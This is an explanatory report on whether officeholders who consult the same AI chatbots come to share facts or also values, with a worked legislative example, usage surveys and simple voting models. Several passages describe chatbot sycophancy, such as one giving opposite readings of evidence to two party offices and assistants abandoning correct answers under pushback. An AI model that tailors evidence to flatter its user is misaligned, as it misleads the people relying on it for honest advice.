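# Do Shared AI Advisers Make Officeholders Want the Same Things, or Only Know the Same Things?

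## The question and the terms it uses

Legislators, ministers and judges rule on far more subjects than they have time to study, so they rely on staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks to read for them. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares AI output with the official explanations of Romanian bills, describes such helpers as people who "filter, synthesize, and frame information for action". It counts large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) as a new addition to the group. Human advisers differ from one office to the next, but the popular chatbots come from a handful of companies, so a legislator, the minister she questions and the judge who later reviews the law may all consult the same one.

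Some people think a shared AI adviser gives officeholders common knowledge and little else, because they still answer to different voters and want different things. Others think an adviser that supplies the options and the evidence also changes what officeholders want. An officeholder is anyone, elected or appointed, with formal power to make, approve or block public decisions. A shared AI adviser is one AI system, or several that give similar answers, that officeholders consult even though their jobs require them to act independently of one another.

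### One bill, three officeholders

Suppose a legislature is voting on a bill to permit a large data centre, a building full of computers that can use as much electricity as a town. Officeholder A represents an industrial district that is short of work. B represents a suburb where people worry about their electricity bills. C represents a farming area, and the site is farmland. All three ask the same AI system what the bill would do and get the same answer, that the data centre would raise electricity prices, replace fields and create jobs, mostly during construction. A favours the bill, while B and C oppose it.

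Then the developer agrees to pay for its own power supply. All three learn this from the AI system and no longer expect the price rise, so B now supports the bill. B cares about household bills exactly as much as before, and the news changed B's position only because of that concern.

"Preference" can mean two things. An officeholder's weights are how much they care about each consideration, here jobs, prices and land. Their position is what they favour on a given bill, which depends on both their weights and their beliefs about the facts. From here on, "preferences" in the strict sense means weights.

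Researchers often use "preferences" to mean positions on policies, which makes their results easy to misread. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) showed American local and state policy makers established expert findings on three policy debates. The policy makers moved their "beliefs and preferences" towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Those preferences are stances on policies, and the result doesn't require that anyone came to care about different things. The same is true of an experiment in *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues (2019). They told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work, which made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. The mayors presumably wanted the revenue already. *Congress and Civil Rights Policy* is more explicit about the order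 of events. It describes legislators updating their beliefs, which induces "new public policy preferences", and compares this with an account in which elections produce the change.

There is a compact way to write the distinction down. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, separate a policy *p*, roughly the text of a law, from its consequence *x*, what happens once the law is in force. They link the two by

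x = p + ω

where ω stands for whatever lawmakers cannot foresee, such as the state of the economy, the weather, or how a court will read the text. Each lawmaker has an ideal point, a consequence he or she likes best, and loses satisfaction with the square of the distance from it. A lawmaker with ideal point x₁ who expects ω to be e₁ will therefore favour the policy p₁ = x₁ − e₁. Two lawmakers differ over policy by

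p₁ − p₂ = (x₁ − x₂) − (e₁ − e₂)

The first bracket is the difference in what the two lawmakers want, and the second is the difference in what they expect. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume everyone starts with the same expectations, so letting these differ is a small extension of their model. If a shared adviser gives both lawmakers the same estimate, the second bracket becomes zero and the first does not change.

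Sharing an estimate does not always bring lawmakers closer together. For example, one lawmaker might want an outcome of 1 and expect ω to be 0.2, while another wants 1.4 and expects 0.6. Both favour a policy of 0.8, because the differences in their aims and expectations happen to cancel out. If both then accept a better estimate of 0.5, they favour 0.5 and 0.9, so the shared information has produced a disagreement. For a bill with several consequences, like the data centre, an officeholder's weights play the role of the ideal point, since they determine which mix of jobs, prices and land the officeholder likes best.

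### Why a check needs people who want different things

A check is an officeholder's or body's formal power to block, delay or review what another does, such as a president's veto, a second chamber's vote or a court's review of a statute. The classic argument for building checks into a government is James Madison's, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed American constitution. Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence favours Madison. Madison wrote that each department "should have a will of its own". Its members need both the constitutional means to resist the other departments and "personal motives" for doing so, because a power protects no one if nobody has a reason to use it. He thought the legislature was bound to be the strongest department in a republic, so he also wanted it split into branches, elected in different ways and connected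 as little as possible.

Two details of Madison's essay complicate the modern debate. The motive he relied on most was officeholders' attachment to their own office and its rights, which they could keep even while agreeing with everyone else about data centres. He also made an exception for judges, whose permanent tenure was supposed to make them independent, so the argument that officeholders answer to different voters does not apply to them.

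### The two views

This report calls the claim that checks survive a shared adviser the information-only view. It has a precedent in the spatial model, the standard model of how legislators vote. Minozzi and Caldeira (2015), in *Social Influence in the U.S. House of Representatives, 1801-1861*, summarise the model as saying that legislators have "fixed and inviolable preferences", and that to cast a vote each needs to know only her ideal point, the status quo and the alternative on offer. Other people can change her vote by giving her something in return, such as money for her district, but they can't change what she likes. If voters and ambition fix an officeholder's aims, an AI adviser can correct B about electricity prices but can't make B stop caring about them.

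Among writers on AI, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come closest to this view. In Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), they call AI "a power-enhancing technology" that will equally help someone who wants more democracy and someone who wants to centralise power. They would like a legislator to turn his principles into the language of a bill with a trustworthy AI tool under his sole control, instead of with lobbyists. In this example, the legislator already has his principles before he uses the tool. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish member of parliament who uses AI to write speeches, gives a similar account of his own work. He wrote in a newspaper column that he chooses the subject and the evidence, Euronews (2025) reported.

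Schneier and Sanders hold the view with reservations, though. They think legislative offices that use AI mainly to encode what party leaders or powerful interest groups prescribe will give up their own power. They also worry about a single dominant AI product spreading through the judiciary, where Madison's exception makes the argument from voters weakest.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by Oliver Marsh and Michele Loi, gives the fullest statement of the opposing claim, the preference-change view. AlgorithmWatch is an organisation in Germany and Switzerland that studies how algorithms affect democracy and rights. Marsh and Loi are interested in chatbots "structuring the thoughts" of people in power, and their best example is Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day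 with chatbots, Claude in particular. He enters unsorted thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks it over and repeats the process, usually four or five times. Afterwards, it would be hard for anyone, including Wildberger, to say which considerations he brought and which came from the chatbot.

Marsh and Loi present their work as preliminary and don't think decision-makers have outsourced their thinking. Virginia Eubanks makes a broader argument in *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025), her *Nature* review of a book by Schneier and Sanders. Schneier and Sanders treat democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions. Eubanks replies that people form their preferences in the course of governing, and that a model which only counts preferences leaves out the part of politics in which people change their minds about what is right.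 In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) add a reason to expect the change to run in one direction. They review research from linguistics, psychology and computer science, and warn that relying on the same models risks standardising language and reasoning.

Each view has a weakness. Political scientists assume fixed preferences because doing so keeps the spatial model simple, not because they have observed that legislators never influence one another. Minozzi and Caldeira argue against the assumption, citing data that show House members who lodged together before the Civil War came to vote more alike. Votes are positions, however, so this does not show that anyone's weights changed. The evidence for the preference-change view mostly concerns thoughts, beliefs and wording, and its proponents infer the effect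 on wants. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of the research warns of the "biases and preferences of AI models finding their way" into legislation. That could happen without changing any officeholder's weights, if the AI system's slant entered through the facts or the choice of options.

### Frames, menus and two kinds of homogenization

The slant can come from an answer's frame, which is a way of presenting a choice that makes some considerations more prominent than others. An answer about the data centre that opens with jobs and reaches farmland in its last paragraph may contain every fact C needs and still leave C thinking mainly about jobs. One of the harder things to find out is whether this changes C's weights or only which of them C has in mind that afternoon.

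A menu is the list of options an adviser puts forward, and it may leave out the one an officeholder would have liked best. C might gladly support a data centre on a disused factory site in A's district. If the adviser offers only approval, rejection, and approval with a local tax, C picks from those, and C's vote changes even though C's weights and beliefs do not. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, gives a reason to expect short menus from AI. In Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* he points out that these systems learn from existing laws, so using them to save time may also mean conforming to past practice.

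"Homogenization" needs the same split as "preference". Information homogenization means that officeholders come to share beliefs about facts and consequences while their weights stay different. Preference homogenization means that the weights themselves move closer together. Writers on AI tend to treat the two as one. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes "belief homogenization". In its account, developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe, which narrows the range of ideas in those answers. Journalists, politicians and citizens then adopt the default framings, and public agreement starts to follow the models' built-in leanings more than shared evidence. This account would class both a belief that the data centre will raise prices by a tenth and a belief that growth matters more than farmland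 as beliefs, although only the second concerns what an officeholder wants.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe an opposing effect, sycophancy, which is chatbots' tendency to fit an answer to what the user seems to want. They say it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. Marsh and Loi tested for sycophancy by having a chatbot answer two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution, each with "medium" confidence. Marsh and Loi attribute the reversal to which politician the chatbot was addressing, but each email also stated that office's own worries, and the answers may have followed those more than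 the names. Marsh and Loi add that similar changes did not have this effect in some other cases. Still, to the extent that A, B and C each get their own opinions back with supporting evidence, sharing one AI system would not make them alike in either sense.

If A, B and C all vote for the data centre, a record of the votes will not show whether they share a set of facts, a short menu or a new set of weights. The difference appears in how they respond to news. Suppose they learn that household bills will double after all. If B goes back to opposing the data centre, B's weights have not changed. If B still supports it for the sake of jobs, as A does, B's weights probably have changed.

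### What hangs on the answer

If the information-only view is right, the main danger of a shared adviser is a shared mistake. One wrong forecast of electricity prices reaches A, B and C on the same day, and B, who has the strongest motive to catch the error, has no other forecast to compare it with. The familiar remedies are better accuracy and a second estimate from a separate source. Officeholders would otherwise still check one another, perhaps better than before, because they would spend less time arguing over facts and more on their real disagreements.

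If the preference-change view is right, the problem would remain even if all the figures were correct. B's suburb would still want low bills, but its representative would no longer care much about them. B could still block the bill but would see no reason to. Official advice usually tells officials to check what chatbots give them, but that would do little here. Marsh and Loi stress that biased answers can be accurate, and Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, complain that such advice often doesn't specify what the checking should involve. The remedy would have to be different advisers for different offices, or some officeholders who work without a chatbot. Voters could eventually replace B, but they could not replace a judge with permanent tenure.

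A short menu of options falls between these cases and is probably the easiest to fix, since C only needs to ask someone other than the chatbot what else is possible.

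## How far officeholders get the same advice from AI

If a chatbot gives C only a few options, C can ask someone else for others, but that helps less if everyone C might ask has consulted the same chatbot. Many officeholders and their staff now use chatbots, and a few American companies make most of the ones they use. Researchers know much less about what officeholders ask and how similar the answers are.

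### Who uses which chatbot

The two chambers of the US Congress allow almost the same AI tools. In spring 2026 the Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, told staff they could use three chatbots at no cost to their offices: Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (2026) reported the message. The House allows Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (August 2026). The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and roughly half are in use.

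But approved lists are a poor guide to what people use. The Senate bars Claude for official work, according to The Next Web's *Congress hasn't written AI's rules yet*. Yet Bobic and Larreal (2026), reporters for the news site NOTUS, found more than a dozen Democratic senators trying out chatbots, most commonly Claude, for private and official purposes. Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, used Claude on his phone to look up energy figures during a hearing.

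CNBC reviewed House spending records for the year to the end of March 2026. According to Quartz, the review found that House offices spent at least $113,740 on AI companies named in the records, with $100,580 (about 88%) going to ChatGPT and the rest to Claude. The Next Web adds that ChatGPT turned up in at least 71 members' offices, roughly one in six. The records leave out free accounts, most of the Senate, and AI bundled with other software, so the 88% figure covers only a small, visible part of the market.

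POPVOX, which analyses legislative data, scanned similar records and put ChatGPT's share at 72%. Its figure is lower because it used a wider definition of AI tools, which included software for transcribing and editing recordings. Among chatbots alone, ChatGPT's share was about 89% by POPVOX's numbers. POPVOX found no payments that named Copilot, even though the House had bought thousands of licences. It also found that the House spent about $6.2 million over the same five quarters on broader data and software suppliers. Some of these sell policy news and bill tracking to many offices, which shared sources of information long before they had chatbots.

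The best repeated survey of AI use in American state legislatures comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association that serves them. In 2024, 20% of the legislative staff surveyed said they used AI in their work, and in 2025, 44% did. McNally reports in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, that ChatGPT and Copilot were the most common tools. Will Clark, who works on the survey, thinks the true figure is higher, because the survey counts only people "willing to admit" to using AI. The share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20% to 23.5%.

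Those figures are for staff, and surveys of legislators themselves are rarer and smaller. In a March 2026 poll of the Ohio legislature, most of the 40 members who replied said they used AI in their work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Ohio has 132 legislators, and those who use AI may have been more likely to reply.

The survey closest to the question of influence is by Penta Group, a consultancy, which questioned 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies between February and April 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI about level with experts and web searches. The answers don't establish that AI is starting to shape how policymakers form opinions, as Axios concluded.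 B's perspective on the data centre was "informed" when B learned that the developer would pay for its own power, but B still wanted the same thing. The sample also mixes elected people with their staff and doesn't cover judges.

Some governments have built their own chatbots, but these can still depend on the same few suppliers. Britain's Redbox, which had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government was winding it down by October, partly because many departments could now get Copilot free. The Cabinet Office is moving to Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, which also power ChatGPT, and only later added others.

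The clearest case of political opponents using the same AI adviser is in the Iowa House. McNally reports that staff of both the Republican and the Democratic caucuses relied on an AI platform called Legible to analyse bills during the 2025 session. A rival caucus is usually the first place to look for a different reading of a bill.

### Looking up, summarising and structuring

How much an AI's answer can frame an issue depends on what the officeholder asks. A factual question is narrow, and another source can reveal a wrong answer. King, for example, wanted to know how much wind and solar capacity there was. Mike Flood, a Republican congressman working on a housing bill, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes, The Washington Post reported. King told Bobic and Larreal that Claude is very useful for data but that "you have to be careful" with its analysis.

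A question that looks factual can also invite policy advice. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. There were seven, most of them mundane, such as which podcasts he should appear on and how to define digital inclusion. But he also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. That question assumes that they are slow, and an answer that lists the causes goes some way towards choosing the remedies. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government refused later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious", so outsiders can't tell whether these seven were typical.

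A summary leaves more to the chatbot, because most of the document must be left out. In Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, some legislators said they had used chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or a vote. They did so because bills move quickly, with the Kansas House voting on 113 of them over two days in February. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who prefers to read testimony "with my own eyes", thinks many of her colleagues have no choice but to use chatbots.

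Errors in a summary are easier to catch than omissions. In AI guidance issued in April 2026, Idaho's legislative staff office told staff to check every figure and statement by hand before using it, and to leave ChatGPT for that final step. This is stricter than most official advice and should catch a wrong number. But it won't reveal that a summary omitted, for example, a bill's clause on farmland, unless the person checking also reads the bill.

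Officeholders can also get AI advice secondhand. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told Transformer that she uses AI to condense long bills into a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. Those colleagues get the points the chatbot selected without using one themselves, though Priestley also shapes the selection by choosing what to send. Members of Congress have staff who could also read the bill, but Vermont's legislators have none. Amber Hulse, a Republican in the South Dakota Senate, also has no staff and uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation.

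AI has the most room to frame an issue when officeholders use it to structure their thinking, because they haven't yet settled what the question is. Wildberger's sessions with Claude are the clearest example. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts, it replied that he had not used any chatbots in his capacity as minister. Marsh and Loi find that hard to reconcile with his interview, because what the digital minister thinks affects what his ministry does. If other offices make the same distinction, official records will leave out the kind of use in which framing could matter most.

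Friedrich Merz, now Germany's chancellor, described a more limited use. He said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on the "active pension", a legislative project of his government, and that its suggestions astonished him, "even down to specific wording". His government had already decided on the project, so the tool helped with how to do it. In Priestley's case, AI came closer to supplying the options. She was using it to compare how states protect the data they hold, and it pointed her to a Californian law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's. She had wanted stronger protection before she asked, but the comparison shaped which version of it Vermont considered. The choice of witnesses helps determine which considerations members of Congress hear about, and a Republican aide told The Washington Post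 that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions.

In the Penta survey, 42% of respondents used AI for background research, 40% for writing and editing, and 34% for brainstorming, which is the use nearest to Wildberger's. People may forget their own habits or describe them generously, so logs are better evidence. *GovChat* gathers 3,216 chatbot conversations, dating from 2023 to 2026, that were obtained through public records requests from 15 state and local jurisdictions in five American states. About a fifth of them, 651, were policy analysis, and the others included contracting, public outreach and ordinary office work. The logs cover government in general, and most of the people in them are probably employees, not officeholders, so that share is a rough guide to what a mayor or a legislator does. *GovChat* also documents officials handing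 chatbots judgments that depend on values, and finds that 19% of the legal citations the chatbots produced were wrong.

### The tariff formula

People who think chatbots already steer policy often point to the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. The rates looked odd because they were high for very poor countries that buy little from the United States. Observers soon worked out that the administration had in effect divided the American trade deficit with each country by American imports from that country, then halved the result. If the United States imports $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $60 billion, the deficit is $40 billion, the ratio is 40% and the tariff is 20%. Several chatbots, when asked for a simple way to "solve" trade deficits, gave much the same formula and warned that it was crude and risky.

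AlgorithmWatch opens its argument with this case but calls it "admittedly unprovable". Nobody has published a prompt or a log from the people who calculated the rates. The formula is simple enough that an official in a hurry could have come up with it without a chatbot. Chatbots learn from what people write, so an official and a chatbot might both have drawn on the same old idea. And the observers questioned the chatbots after the announcement, when they already knew what answer they were looking for.

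Even proof that a chatbot supplied the formula would show only that it gave Donald Trump a number for something he already wanted, since he had argued for tariffs for decades. The more useful evidence is that people who put the question to chatbots from different companies got much the same answer, which anybody could check at the time.

### Why one chatbot can give different answers

Two people who consult the same chatbot don't always get the same advice. The advice depends on how the question is phrased, on what the chatbot can tell about the person asking, and partly on chance, since most chatbots vary their wording from one attempt to the next.

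In AlgorithmWatch's test with the emails from Saskia Esken's and Friedrich Merz's offices, Marsh and Loi wrote a single prompt in the voice of a policy analyst preparing for a committee hearing in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The prompt contained both emails and asked for a reply to each. In a single response, the chatbot gave the two offices opposite readings of the evidence. Both emails asked for an "evidence-based" view that acknowledged uncertainty, which was meant as a safeguard but didn't prevent the reversal.

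Besides the names and the worries in the emails, the prompt may have helped cause the reversal, because it told the chatbot to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which is close to an instruction to please. A cleaner test would have kept the emails identical and changed only the name. The test shows that a reversal can happen but not how often, and Marsh and Loi don't claim that the pattern is general. They had to invent the prompts, because governments seldom release real ones. They ran many variants automatically, used other AI models to help assess the answers, and read some of the answers themselves. In some cases the chatbot pointed out that the user wanted support for a conclusion already reached.

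In a second test they changed only the stated source of an argument. They asked the chatbot to rate, from 0 to 1, an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. It gave the argument 0.78 when they attributed it to an economic research institute at the university ETH Zurich. When they attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, it gave 0.58 and explained that the foundation was unlikely to have written them. It likewise marked down an argument for fiscal restraint when it came from the SPD. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded a known opponent. Politicians who break with their own side often make compromise possible, and an adviser that marks down such arguments would make them a little harder to use.

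The replies to the two emails look like sycophancy, whose origin is fairly well understood. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found some form of sycophancy in all of them, such as giving up a correct answer when the user questioned it. In the ratings data, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Sycophancy also changes from version to version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering, and the company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

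Among officeholders, sycophancy could even widen disagreement. Suppose A asks about the data centre and mentions unemployment, while C mentions the loss of farmland. Each may get a reply saying that the evidence favours their own side. They would then disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. In the equation from Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the second bracket, the gap between what two lawmakers expect, gets wider while the first stays the same. A and C will both go into the debate more confident, because an apparently neutral source has agreed with them.

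Legislators may be more exposed to flattering answers than most users, because they have often reached a conclusion before they consult the chatbot. Priestley, a legislator herself, says that legislators are often building a case for something they are trying to pass, which sets up a situation in which the data could be biased. They could also ask for the opposing case, but they have little reason to when they are in a hurry to win a vote. The prompt tests measure only the chatbots' answers, so finding out whether flattering answers harden people's views requires experiments on users.

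But a chatbot can be sycophantic only if it has some sign of the user's opinions. A bare question such as King's about solar capacity contains none, so it will probably get much the same answer whoever types it. Some offices are now giving their chatbots much more information about a politician's views. The office of Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, has built a "JDA bot", named after his initials, and fed it everything he has published, to keep track of his positions. A Democratic staffer told The Washington Post that their office wants to use a politician's past statements to make the chatbot write in the politician's voice. Advice from a tool like that should differ from one office to the next, but it risks repeating the politician's old views back to him.

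Other habits make the advice more similar. Official guides often recommend a standard template for prompts. Idaho's has four parts (a role, a task, a format and a source), and its worked example begins by telling the model to act as a legislative researcher. Officials who follow the same template are likely to get more similar answers than those who write their own prompts. Marsh and Loi worry that a group of officials could mistake several copies of one reply for a consensus. They add that nobody could detect this by reviewing each official's work separately. Some guides, though, suggest telling the chatbot which minister a briefing is for, which should make the answers differ more. Companies also make answers more uniform. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise any politician or party, so staffers from either side who ask for an attack on the other get the same refusal.

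### Why different chatbots can give similar answers

Chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes, so an office that uses a different one from its rivals, or uses two, gets less protection than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

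Suppose B distrusts the forecast of electricity prices and asks a second chatbot. If both are wrong but disagree, B at least learns that something is amiss, but if they are wrong in the same way, B becomes more confident in the mistake. That would happen in 60% of the cases where both chatbots are wrong, if the rate from exam-style questions applied here. But those questions have fixed options and a price forecast doesn't, so the real rate for B could be quite different.

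Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but also that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) report the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so they measured only the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The most likely reason is that companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods. If the trend has continued, the best chatbots will be the least useful for checking one another's advice.

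We can learn little about brainstorming from exam questions, because brainstorming has no wrong answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real users. In one demonstration, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a small one in which it was a weaver. A minister who asks Claude for "two or three more ideas", as Wildberger does, may therefore get much the same ideas as an opponent who asks ChatGPT. But it is easy to give an unoriginal metaphor, and a detailed question about pensions would give the models more to respond to.

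These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier and put the same question to every model without saying who was asking, whereas officeholders usually reveal something about themselves. Together with AlgorithmWatch's test, the results suggest that the wording of a question can matter more than the brand of chatbot. Two offices of the same party that use rival chatbots may get more similar advice than two offices of opposing parties that use the same one. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though it would not be hard.

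### Whether the parties use different chatbots

Parties could still drift towards different AI systems, and there are signs of this among campaign professionals. A group of newsletter authors and consultants surveyed 68 of them, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 82% of the Democrats named Claude as their model of choice, while 74% of the Republicans said they used ChatGPT most. About 45% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Katie Harbath, one of the organisers, thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be part of the reason for the split. With some 34 people on each side, each person accounts for about three percentage points, so the percentages are rough. The difference in preference for Claude is too large to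 be explained by the small sample alone, but the survey was online and its respondents may not be typical.

Campaign staff don't hold office, although many of them advise people who do. The evidence from Congress is more mixed. Bobic and Larreal found the same liking for Claude among Democratic senators. In the House, however, spending records show ChatGPT in 44 Democratic offices and 27 Republican ones, and only $13,160 spent on Claude in total. The party gap there is in how much offices spend, with Democratic offices spending more than three times as much on AI as Republican ones. Yet in Penta's survey, 69% of Republican policymakers said they used AI daily, against 57% of Democrats. Free accounts and House-wide Copilot licences could explain why the spending and survey results differ.

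The chatbot a politician prefers may not be the one that shapes their work. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, told The Washington Post that she prefers Grok. One of her staffers prefers Claude, and text from Claude, including a time stamp, appeared in the summary of an amendment she had filed to the annual defence bill.

Even if Republican and Democratic officeholders used entirely different AI models, they might not get opposite advice. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as leaning furthest, followed by xAI's, and Google's as close to neutral. People who chose xAI's Grok as an alternative were therefore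 getting answers that readers also saw as left-leaning. xAI has changed Grok since, and the study measured how readers perceived the answers, not how the answers would affect what an officeholder does.

If the parties end up with different AI advisers, the advice will differ between Democrats and Republicans, whereas Madison wanted resistance between the branches of government. A president and a congressional majority of the same party would consult the same system, and a second opinion would come mostly from members without the votes to block anything.

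## Facts, weights and options: how advice changes a vote

Officeholders who get the same advice may start to vote the same way, even if they belong to different parties or branches. The advice could change what they believe a bill will do, how much they care about each of its effects, or which versions of the bill they compare. A small model with invented numbers shows how each of these changes can affect a vote, and why the vote alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

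### The expectancy-value model

Psychologists and political scientists often describe attitudes with the expectancy-value model. In this model, a person's attitude to something depends on the effects they expect from it and on how much they care about each effect. For an officeholder judging a bill,

score = sum over all considerations of (weight × believed effect)

Positive effects are improvements and negative effects are harms. Each officeholder's weights add up to 1. Rejecting the bill changes nothing and scores zero, so an officeholder supports the bill if its score is above zero and opposes it if its score is below zero.

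The table gives the weights that the three officeholders from the first section put on the data centre's effects, and the effects they all expect after asking the same AI adviser. They have the same facts but different weights. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Jobs | Prices | Land | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the bill | +5 | −3 | −2 | |
| A (industrial district) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +2.0 |
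| B (suburb) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| C (farming area) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

For example, A's score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−2) = +2.0. The −3 for prices means households pay more for electricity.

Each effect is scored in points on a common scale. Suppose the adviser forecasts 300 permanent jobs, and all three officeholders agree to score them +5. Any difference in how much those jobs matter to A and to C then belongs in their weights. Real advice doesn't separate effects from weights so neatly, because someone has to decide that 300 jobs deserve a +5, and an adviser that calls them "a major boost to employment" has already made part of that decision.

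### Changing the facts

The scores in the table fit the information-only view. A, B and C agree on every fact but still vote two to one against the bill. A's score is 3.2 points above B's, and the gap comes entirely from the difference in their weights.

New facts can change a vote without removing the difference between officeholders. When the developer agreed to pay for its own power supply, the effect on prices went from −3 to 0. B's score rose to +0.6 and C's only to −0.2, so B switched and C didn't, as in the first section.

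But shared facts can also end the disagreement. Suppose the adviser wrongly counts temporary construction jobs as permanent and puts the effect on jobs at +12. The scores become +6.2 for A, +0.2 for B and +0.6 for C. All three now support the bill, though their weights haven't changed. The mistake has to be large, because C supports the bill only if the estimate is above +9 and B only if it is above +11. A much smaller mistake would be enough on a bill that B and C already found nearly acceptable.

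The false figure brings A and B to the same vote, but it also widens the gap between their scores for the bill from 3.2 points to 6.0. A cares three times as much about jobs as B does, so each extra point on jobs raises A's score by three times as much.

An omission can change a vote just as a wrong number can. If the adviser's summary leaves out the clause on farmland, C, who would have objected to it more than the other officeholders, expects no effect on land. C's score then rises from −0.8 to +0.4, and C supports the bill. B's score rises too, but only to −0.8, so B still opposes it.

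Sharing an adviser matters here because it makes mistakes coincide. Suppose an adviser makes the jobs mistake one time in ten. If B and C consult separate advisers whose mistakes are independent, both will support the bill by mistake one time in a hundred. If they consult the same adviser, both will do so one time in ten. Two chatbots from rival companies probably fall somewhere in between, because different models often make the same errors.

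### Changing the weights

A frame can be described by the weights a reader would need to find the answer's balance right. Suppose an answer about the data centre has every figure right but leans towards jobs, and its frame's weights are 0.8 on jobs, 0.1 on prices and 0.1 on land. A reader who fully adopted these weights would score the bill at 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 2, or +3.5.

Most officeholders wouldn't adopt them completely. Suppose that each one moves a fraction λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the way from their own weights to those of the frame:

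new weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ × frame's weight

An officeholder with a λ of 0 ignores the frame, and one with a λ of 1 takes it over entirely. The score is a sum of weights times effects, so it moves by the same fraction:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × 3.5

The last term is the same for every officeholder, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the gap between any two scores is multiplied by 1 − λ. C's score reaches zero when λ is about 0.19, and B's when it is about 0.26. At λ = 0.3 the scores are +2.45 for A, +0.21 for B and +0.49 for C. All three officeholders now support the bill, although 70% of the original gap between any two scores remains.

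B's new weights are 0.38 on jobs, 0.45 on prices and 0.17 on land. B still cares most about prices, and could honestly tell the suburb so while voting for the data centre. Preference homogenization may therefore be hard to spot by asking politicians about their priorities, since B would list them in almost the same order as before.

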